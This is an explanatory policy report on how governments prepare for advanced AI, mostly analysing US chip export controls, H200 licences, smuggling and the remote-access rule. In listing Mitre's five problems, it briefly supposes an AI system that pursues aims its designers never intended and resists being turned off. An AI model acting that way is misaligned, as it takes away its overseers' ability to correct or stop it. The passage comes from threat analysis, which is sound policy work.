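# Policy risks in national preparation for advanced AI: how government choices can fail

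## What does preparing for advanced AI involve, and what counts as a policy failure?

National preparation for advanced AI is what a government does, or chooses not to do, because AI may soon do much of the skilled work humans do now. It includes export rules for computer chips, laws on how companies build and release AI models, public funding, emergency plans, and talks with allies and rivals. Any of these can go wrong, and the harm from a mistaken policy is separate from the harm the technology might do on its own.

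### What governments are preparing for

Advanced AI means AI systems able to do much of the work of skilled people across many fields, including AI research. Most writers use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly this, but they differ on its exact boundaries. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, describes it as cognition at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) sets the threshold at the level of human experts.

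Other definitions start from what such a system would do to a state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records three descriptions from speakers at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol, attended by about 80 people from government, industry and research. One speaker pictured millions of programmers limited only by compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. Another pictured "deception machines" that keep governments and militaries in a permanent fog. A third described a system that speeds up AI research itself. The choice of definition affects what officials monitor, since one who worries about the programmers will count data centres, while one who worries about self-accelerating research needs to know what happens inside the laboratories.

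Governments are preparing for advanced AI now partly because AI already acts with less supervision than it used to. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), by Brian Jackson of RAND, cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter reported at least moderate use of AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, and only one in five claimed a mature way of governing them. These figures exclude companies that don't use AI, and they measure how much agents are used rather than how capable they are.

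In May, Mahmood (2026) wrote in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in infrastructure that people had thought secure, and that companies no longer released their best models to the public. He concluded that model releases had become national security events. Mahmood writes for an advocacy group that wants a larger federal strategy, so he is arguing for a policy as well as describing the situation.

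Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2025 that it could come within the decade. The Federation of American Scientists compared his view with those of sceptics who expected it to take ten to twenty years and others who thought the idea too incoherent to plan around. Participants at the Capitol meeting noted that past forecasts had been unreliable, and that many experts' estimates had kept getting shorter.

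Forecasters disagree about how AI will progress as well as when. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out the positions of two groups that published opposing accounts in April 2025. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world radically within ten years, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI systems automate AI research. The *AI as Normal Technology* group expects steady yearly growth like that of earlier technologies. Much therefore depends on whether automating AI research would make it much faster. If it would, a government that planned on having years to prepare could have only months.

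Mitre and Predd treat advanced AI as a credible possibility and leave the date open. They argue that assuming otherwise would leave the United States with no ideas when it arrived. Their colleagues add in RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it begins. Many people at the Capitol meeting went further and said that uncertainty strengthens the case for acting early.

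That last argument works well for cheap preparations but less well for expensive ones. An emergency plan that goes unused for twenty years costs very little. A large building programme, or a law written around today's models, may cost a great deal if the forecast is off by twenty years. This is why so much writing on the subject focuses on "no-regret" measures, which are worth their cost in every scenario considered.

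### Dangers from the technology and dangers from policy

The most convenient list of what the technology might do comes from Jim Mitre, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in March 2025. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd and named these:

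1. Wonder weapons. A sudden new capability might give whoever has it first a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back.
2. Systemic shifts. AI might change what makes a military or an economy strong, for instance by favouring those who hide over those who seek, or mass over precision. Here the states that adopt the technology well gain most, whoever invented it.
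3. Empowered nonexperts. AI might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to an amateur the steps towards a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is a long way from building one, but he thinks that advances in other fields are making the building easier too.
4. Artificial entities. A system might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, pursue aims its designers never intended, and in the extreme case resist attempts to turn it off.
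5. Instability. Countries racing for the technology might stumble into a conflict. What each believes about the other's progress could matter as much as the progress.

Instability doesn't quite fit on a list of things the technology does, because it comes from governments and companies pursuing advanced AI and could arise even if nobody ever built it. In a talk that NSI (2025) summarised under the same title, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the problems could make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first gives a rival who sees it a reason to start its own programme, or to strike before the first one finishes.

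A policy failure mode is a way in which a government's action or inaction leaves the country worse off than an available alternative would have. A country can suffer a disaster without any policy failure if its government could not have prevented it. A government can also fail when no disaster occurs, if a different policy would have brought more growth or safety. A failure need not be anyone's fault, since a decision can be reasonable given what officials knew and still turn out worse than the one they rejected.

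Every claim that a policy failed rests on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. Some of these estimates are far better than others. A chipmaker that loses a sale can point to the missing revenue in its accounts, but there is no such record of a war that did not happen or a laboratory accident that a safety rule prevented.

"Worse off" also needs a measure. Jackson proposes net benefit, which is a country's gains from AI after subtracting the harm from the accidents, misuse and disruption that come with them. An invented example shows how this measure can affect strategy. If one country gets advanced AI immediately, gains 10 units a year from it and loses 6 to incidents, it nets 4 units a year. If a second country starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 3, it nets 7. By the end of the fifth year, the second country has accumulated 21 units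 and the first has 20. A government that measured success by arriving first would still have counted the first country's five years as a success.

The sum depends on countries continuing to compete after one of them has won the initial sprint. If the winner's head start gives it a wonder weapon, the later years may not matter. Jackson also acknowledges leaving out how gains and losses are distributed within a country, so a policy could raise the national total and still leave a large part of the population poorer.

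### The instruments

A government has six main kinds of instrument for preparing for advanced AI. Export controls require a licence to send specified goods or technology to specified countries or users. For AI, these are mostly chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls hold back a foreign rival by restricting the firms that would supply it. Domestic rules apply to companies that build or use AI at home, and may require them to test a model, report an accident or wait for permission.

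Public spending can pay for research, computing capacity, electricity and training, and for civil servants who understand the technology. Emergency powers allow a government to give orders in a crisis that it could not normally give, such as telling a cloud provider to shut down a customer's computing job. Diplomacy includes cooperating with allies in the supply chain and making arrangements with rivals to avoid misreading each other. The sixth instrument is the government's own use of AI, which Jackson describes as spreading quickly from administrative systems to national defence. This use gives the government influence as a large customer, but also exposes it directly to whatever goes wrong.

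These differ a great deal in how much attention they get. The Federation of American Scientists drew six policy options from the Capitol meeting:

- definitions of advanced AI that rest on what systems can do
- government capacity to test models independently
- wargames and contingency plans
- trusted channels for information from AI developers
- a coordination hub modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center
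- closer work with allies

None of the six restricts exports or forbids a company to build or release a model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the meeting and was a partner in it, so the choice of guests may have tilted the results. Even so, the results differ greatly from the public argument about AI policy, which is mostly about controls and regulation.

### The usual framing

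In that argument, a government can restrict its rivals, and it can choose whether to restrict its own companies. A 2025 Foreign Affairs article described Washington's approach as denying China key components through export restrictions and speeding up the development of AI models at home. The aim has outlasted a change of president. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, warned in October 2024 that the country could squander its lead, and one of the second Trump administration's first executive orders declared a goal of global AI dominance.

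A similar framing treats security and innovation as a trade-off: every safety rule slows innovation somewhat, every exemption allows some danger, and the government's task is to find the right balance between the two.

The debate has settled on export controls and domestic regulation for decent reasons. Both have legal force, unlike a national strategy document, and firms that ignore them face penalties. They also impose the largest visible costs, which fall on companies that can measure them and complain, so researchers have something to count. The trade-offs are real, since engineers could otherwise spend the time they put into safety reports on improving the model.

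Defenders of the framing can also argue that technical leadership comes first, because a country without leading models or chips will have little to spread through its economy or to bargain with abroad. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank whose Commission on AI reported in 2026, takes a much wider view of strategy but still treats the lead in capability as urgent, particularly because of recent models' cybersecurity capabilities.

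The objection to this framing is that it leaves out most of what decides how a country fares. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) make this objection most directly in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They accept that the technology needs a plan, and they credit the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 with a wide range of useful steps, but they think the country needs a broader plan than one for the technology alone. They offer six archetypal strategies to show what that broader plan might look like.

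The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As lists them in a summary that ChatGPT wrote, so the wording may not match RAND's. In that version the aims are to:

- keep the US lead in the technology
- spread AI through the domestic economy
- make the United States the hub of the world's AI infrastructure
- ensure safety at home
- share the benefits among Americans
- share them with the rest of the world

If the list is right, the debate over controls and regulation is mainly about the American lead and safety at home, and only briefly covers the other four aims. Treating policy as a single choice between more and less restriction also obscures conflicts between the aims. For example, refusing to sell chips to a country may protect the American lead, but it gives that country a reason to build on someone else's infrastructure, which weakens the hub.

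Mazarr has since taken this point further. The event page for RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) presents success in the AI era as a social challenge, not strictly a technological one, and RAND's newsletter *AI and Global Power* (2026) lists public-sector competence among the steps he recommends. Mitre told the senators that in past military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) builds a strategy on that idea, describing the contest with China as a marathon of adoption for which the United States is preparing poorly.

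*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. It names two prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI systems and still have a meaningful say over their own affairs, and competing powers must have a security arrangement stable enough for anyone to build such a way of living. Each depends on the other. For example, a government that believes it is about to lose a war will not wait for safety tests. The usual framing treats the foreign and domestic levers as separate, but on this account a country that relies heavily on one may make the other ineffective.

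Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of their paper for a centre at Fudan University, highlighted its claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that rule out their self-determination. One editor's choice of emphasis is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, but avoiding such futures is a goal that cannot be described as "restrict the rival".

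These criticisms come from Mazarr, Agachi, Predd and Jackson, who all publish through RAND, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent researchers would be. None of them has shown, and perhaps nobody could yet show, that countries with broad AI strategies do better than countries with narrow ones. A broad strategy also carries its own risk, since a government with thirty priorities may not give any of them enough attention.

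The right policy depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The Atlantic Council's commission says it cannot, because progress in any domain is "constrained by the weakest link in another". If so, a country with superb chips and too little electricity gains almost nothing from better chips, and the narrow debate is about the wrong problem. If strengths do substitute for one another, it makes sense to build on the greatest strength as far as possible. The answer probably depends on which two areas are being compared. For example, money can bring in some foreign talent, but excellent research can't make up for having nobody to call in an emergency.

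After leaving office, Sullivan came to a similar worry about relying entirely on one view. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people who prioritize frontier breakthroughs assume that breakthroughs build on each other and are hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the reverse. Whichever side is wrong will have wasted money and possibly lost the lead. The policies usually debated therefore depend on assumptions about the technology that people rarely state.

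### Four questions to put to any policy

Widening the debate leaves a very large number of possible failures to consider. Four questions help to sort them. The questions overlap, one policy can do badly on several at once, and sorting failures this way does not show how likely they are.

1. Was it too early or too late? A control on a chip does little if it takes effect after the buyers it was meant to stop have filled their warehouses.
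2. Did it aim at the wrong target? A law that covers only the largest models misses a small one that can do the same damage.
3. Was it beyond the government's means to carry out? An order to shut down a dangerous system is useless if no official can find out which data centre is running it.
4. Is it hard to reverse? A government that lets a company publish a model's trained parameters cannot call back the copies if it changes its mind.

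## How can export controls on AI chips fail?

US controls on AI chips depend on a chain of cause and effect. If companies in a rival country can buy fewer advanced chips, they have less compute, so they train weaker models, train them later, or run fewer copies of the ones they have. The delay gives the United States time to work on safety or extend its lead, or leverage to trade for something else it wants.

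Export controls on AI chips fail if they don't limit China's access to computing power, or if that limit doesn't slow its AI development. Keeping chips out of China achieves little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia, and a shortage of computing power achieves little if Chinese engineers learn to manage with less. The policy can also fail even if it does delay China, if the harm from lost sales and disputes with friendly countries outweighs the benefit of the delay.

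### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants export licences, began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, as it recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It has rewritten the rules several times since. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls have expanded progressively "in fits and starts".

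The first rewrite of the rule fixed a threshold that missed useful chips. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that in October 2023 the Bureau replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area. By then Chinese companies had been buying the slower-connecting chips for months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

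In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allies and partners would have been exempt, and many other countries would have had a cap on the chips they could receive. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The older controls on China stayed in place, but the government had nothing ready to replace the Diffusion Rule.

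President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau put the decision into law in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Instead of presuming that it would refuse licences for these exports, it would now consider each application separately for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

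EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists three conditions that applicants had to meet: the sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

### What the licences allowed

An export control can fail because officials grant too many exceptions. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).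 J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868, across 21 applications, in a summary dated 11 May 2026. That is about 26 percent of the number requested.

EconoTimes gives the approvals for the best-known buyers, including their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
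| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and they account for 272,000, or 31 percent, of the 879,000 AI chips the US approved for China. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

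The dates weaken this criticism. The Pentagon put Tencent on the list in January 2025, but it added the other three companies in February 2026, withdrew that listing, and restored it only in June, according to BusinessToday's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). When Commerce approved the licences, only Tencent's 150,000 chips, or 17 percent of the total, were for a listed company. The Bureau also approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted.

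The Commerce Department replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). A Bureau spokesperson added that the Bureau had already shared both approvals and rejections with Congress (Goel, 2026). Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complies with US export law.

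Approval also does not mean the chips have been delivered. The Bureau's tables list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance but none had received a chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

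Sales then picked up. BusinessToday reports that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, before it halted shipments. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or about 9 percent of the number approved. The records are therefore good evidence of what officials were willing to allow, but little evidence of how much compute China gained.

Officials seem to have been both slow and hurried in approving chip exports. Nvidia complained of a process lasting more than half a year, and applications piled up after Trump's announcement. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Mast's remedy is the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can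 with large arms sales. This would make hasty approvals harder, but it would also slow approvals that nobody objects to.

### Smuggling and the people who are supposed to stop it

A typical smuggler buys the chips through a new or existing company in a country that can import them legally, then sends them on to China. The smuggler looks like any other customer to the seller, so the seller and government inspectors have to find out who is behind the order and where the chips end up.

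The case that has drawn the most attention involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. That figure covers everything Megaspeed reportedly agreed to buy, so it only sets an upper limit on what the company could have diverted.

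*U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a timeline of the case from the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and the Bureau's agents inspected a site in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

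Even on this account, at least four months passed between the opening of the case and the request for Nvidia's records, and Megaspeed remained a customer throughout. House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, and the matter is still under review. The answer matters for policy because hiring more inspectors would help if the bureau was understaffed, but much less if it gave in to a company.

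Licensed sales may also have been exposed to smuggling. Nvidia's license applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast calls fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters visited both firms' addresses and found empty offices, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Mast left open whether the Bureau had approved any sales through them.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, says that the Bureau "has failed to enforce the rules". Congress is partly responsible, since it decides how much money the Bureau gets. Enforcement takes a lot of staff time. Once the host government agrees to a visit, an inspector has to travel to the data centre, count the servers and compare them with sales records, and the owner can move the chips the following week. Every condition in the January rule, such as a Chinese buyer's promise to screen its users, adds something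 that officials should check after the sale.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that rents chips over a network never takes possession of them, so the chips don't have to enter China. The Bureau's general advice used to be that cloud computing services fall outside export law because the provider ships nothing to the user (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

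Later statements made it less clear whether the controls covered renting chips. The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the Bureau did not expressly say whether renting counted. In May 2025 it warned that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes this policy, which did not impose a general ban.

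Companies acted as if renting computing power to Chinese customers were legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but the article suggests there was little reason to smuggle chips when companies could apparently sell the computing power lawfully.

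The Bureau acted against rentals with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November 2026, and the Bureau will take comments until 19 January 2027. The main terms are these:

- Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, or whose parent company is. China is one of 22 such countries.
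- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones.
- The rule reaches chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts serving these customers above the threshold needs a licence, and one that already did so has 90 days to get one, which runs to 17 February 2027.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site shows its users, are exempt.
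- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The rule also formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau will consider each application to rent chips to Chinese companies separately, as it does with the H200, so such rentals are not forbidden. How strict the rule is will therefore depend on licensing decisions that nobody has seen yet.

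The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips. Chips with twice the TPP would reach the threshold at about 380.

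DeepSeek reported training V3, one of the best open-weight models of late 2024, on 2,048 chips, about 2.7 times the 760-chip threshold. The run took roughly 2.8 million chip-hours in total, which would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 760 chips. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting one large cluster to train a frontier model without a licence, but a company willing to wait five months could still repeat the V3 run.

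The threshold looks very strict compared with the H200 licences. The 75,000 Nvidia chips approved for Alibaba come to about 99 times the amount that a data centre can now rent out without permission. The two policies came from the same government within a year, yet they imply very different views of how much compute is dangerous. They don't formally contradict each other, because both require a licence.

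The threshold counts capacity at a single data centre, or at centres that share work as one system, so a company might avoid it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for running many copies of a finished model. A company could also exploit the exemption for recommender systems, because the same chips can recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. The Bureau requires that exempt systems do nothing else and that their operators file a report, but without good checks a false report could go unnoticed.

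A Chinese company could also use a foreign customer as a front. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau's rule covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company. Exporters must find out who owns or controls a data centre's customers, and if the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knew. This shifts much of the checking from officials to companies, which helps a bureau with few inspectors but relies on firms that earn money from the sale.

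The rule may also be legally weak. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate rentals. The Bureau now claims to have some of those powers already. It also argues that the 2023 rule always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company bought them or rented more than half of the computing power, and it advises anyone who broke that requirement to come forward. A company facing penalties could cite the Bureau's earlier advice in court.

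The Bureau of Industry and Security does not seem fully committed to the rule either. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's official term for AI, the Bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that departments disagreed about issuing it. If the Bureau was already distancing itself from the rule on the day of its release, it may not enforce it vigorously.

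### Substitutes, lost sales and friendly countries

Controls can also fail slowly, by helping Chinese chipmakers develop substitutes that make the controls useless. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, Chinese chipmakers gain customers they would not have won in open competition, and the revenue pays for better chips. Controls on chipmaking equipment are supposed to prevent this by limiting how many good chips Chinese factories can make, so the risk depends largely on how well those controls work.

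US officials already take the substitutes seriously. In May 2025 the Bureau warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US export rules, which suggests it expected some of them to want the chips. According to BusinessToday, the Chinese government first allowed H200 sales only in the quarter before October's, months after the United States had agreed to them. One plausible motive is to protect the market for Chinese chips. If so, Beijing is willing to accept less compute now for independence later, and selling it more American chips would slow substitution less than American sellers hope.

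American chipmakers argue that lost sales weaken the United States directly. SIA (2024), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, told the Bureau that overseas markets account for more than 80 percent of US chip sales. That revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. Lost sales do reduce research funding, but the 80 percent figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country, and the association's members would benefit from looser rules.

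For AI chips, however, current figures suggest that Nvidia can pay for its research without sales to China. Its $2.4 billion from H200 sales there was about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, which implies a total of around $109 billion. But those sales were made under tight licences, and the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would be worth about $100 billion at the same assumed price of $30,000 each.

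Sellers lose much of that money only if factories have spare capacity. When factories can't make enough AI chips for everyone, a chip refused to Alibaba goes to an American or European customer instead. The January rule requires that exports not reduce the supply to American customers, which suggests that officials were worried about a shortage. A shortage would weaken the lost-sales argument for now.

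Export controls also burden friendly countries. The Diffusion Rule put most of the world under a licensing system in order to control China, and protests helped end it before the Bureau enforced it. The November rule is narrower, but it affects more countries than the five whose data centres now face licence requirements. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and will have immediate trouble getting their chips made unless they already have approval. The Bureau has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Threats may produce cooperation, but a country that expects more of them has a reason to look for another supplier.

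Governments can also trade controls away. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklists. In November, after a trade truce between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The H200 decision, with its 25 percent payment to the government, gave the US government a financial interest in approving more sales.

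If the purpose of a control is leverage, the government has to use that leverage at some point, and trading the control away is justified if the government gets enough in return. A government makes a bad deal when it gives up something hard to rebuild for money or a promise that lasts a year. Frequent trading also undermines the claim that the controls exist for security, and allies who have given up their own sales to support them will notice. The administration announced the November rule in the week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which is evidence that trade talks don't always loosen controls.

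### Have the controls held China back?

Comparing Chinese and American models, the obvious test of export controls, gives both supporters and critics an argument. In a letter of 12 November 2026 asking for tighter controls, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best AI trails America's by six to nine months, according to EconoTimes. Supporters can say the controls have preserved an American lead, while critics can say that China is only months behind after four years of restrictions.

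The size of the lag is uncertain because outsiders can compare only the models they have access to. If Mahmood is right that American companies no longer release their best models to the public, the true lag may be longer than it looks. Chinese companies publish many of their leading models with open weights. For the capabilities of those models, the lag behind the American frontier is also roughly the time before anyone, including people whom no export control targets, can download something similar.

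Neither side's argument follows from China's lag alone, because the effect of the controls depends on how far behind China would have been without them. Suppose China is eight months behind the United States. If it would have been three months behind without controls, they added five months to the U.S. lead. If it would have been eight months behind anyway, they added nothing. If it would have been twelve months behind, because its government would have seen less reason to invest in AI, the controls shortened the lead by four months.

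Even if the controls work well, the restricted country's best models are likely to be only a short time behind the leading ones. A company that comes second needs fewer resources because it can read published research, learn from the leading models' outputs and avoid experiments that failed. A shortage of chips may show up more clearly in how much AI a country can use, which a comparison of the best models doesn't measure. If two countries had equally good models but one had a quarter of the other's compute, it could run about a quarter as many copies. This would matter a great deal if the copies were doing research or searching for software vulnerabilities.

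If China lagged far behind the United States in AI, that would not prove that the export controls work. China could be behind because American companies have more money or have attracted more of the best researchers.

Checking each link separately is more informative. The strongest evidence that Chinese companies are short of compute is how much they try to buy and rent. Companies sought permission to sell them 3.4 million chips in about half a year, and Chinese companies rented enough capacity abroad to help make small Southeast Asian economies major chip importers. But the applications may exaggerate the shortage, because a buyer that expects to receive only a fraction of its request has a reason to ask for too much. Alibaba's request for 950,000 chips may be an example.

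Official sales have done little so far to relieve China's chip shortage, since China accounted for about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its best recent quarter. But that figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made in Chinese factories, which matter most in judging whether the controls work.

The record is also a poor guide to what strict controls would do, because the United States has never had them for long. The H800 was legal until October 2023, renting appeared to be legal until November 2026, and H200 licences are still available. If the controls have had little effect, the reason could be that chip controls don't work or that these had large gaps.

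### Tighter, looser or better enforced

People who want tighter controls can point out that chips are the easiest part of AI to restrict, because only a few companies make the best ones and, unlike ideas or software, they have to be physically shipped. Demand in the licensing records suggests that more chips would make a real difference to Chinese developers. Delaying those developers by a few months could also matter far more than it seems, because a six-month lead could become very large if AI systems begin to automate AI research and progress speeds up as sharply as *AI 2027* predicts. Supporters of this view would end H200 sales and lower the rental threshold. Many would also require chips to report their location, which could later help governments verify an agreement to limit AI development.

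The case for looser controls is that the United States can threaten to cut off a country that depends on American chips, but loses that leverage if it forces the country to build its own. When the Bureau opened sales of the H200, it argued that the change was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Selling chips that are two generations old also brings in money and weakens the market for Huawei, and a less restrictive policy may give China less reason to treat AI as a contest. But this approach only works if China buys the chips. China delayed the purchases that were supposed to make it dependent, and Nvidia eventually stopped the shipments itself.

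Better enforcement is useful under either strict or loose rules. If nobody enforces strict rules, honest sellers lose business to smugglers. Loose rules need enforcement too, because the H200 licences are safe only if the chips stay with the approved buyers and those buyers screen their users. Hiring more inspectors and speeding up investigations would have small drawbacks compared with losing a market or getting into a dispute with an ally, so the government would have little reason to regret doing so. But inspectors can't stop a sale that the Bureau has licensed, or enter a data centre if the host government refuses.

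Enforcement aside, whether to refuse to sell H200 chips to China depends mostly on how soon Chinese factories can make equally good chips in large numbers. If that is ten years away, each refused sale keeps compute out of China for a long time, but if it is only two, refusing gains very little and the United States permanently loses a customer.

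## How can domestic AI regulation fail, by excess or by absence?

Domestic regulation acts on the companies that build, sell or use AI inside a country, including foreign companies that want customers there, whereas export controls act on foreign buyers. Regulation fails by excess when the benefits a rule destroys outweigh the harm it prevents. It fails by absence when a government could have prevented harm with a rule that it never wrote, wrote too late or didn't enforce. One law can fail both ways, for example if it burdens a harmless hiring tool but doesn't cover a dangerous model.

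### Acting before the facts are in

In 1980 David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. As Chesterman explains in *When to Regulate AI* (2023), a government could control a technology in its early years but knows too little about the harm to justify slowing it down. Once the harm is obvious, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote that the social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

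Chesterman gives the example of the motor car. A British Royal Commission studied its dangers in 1906 and thought the main one was the dust that cars threw up, a harm people could already see. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments are trying to cut them in economies that depend on cars and lorries.

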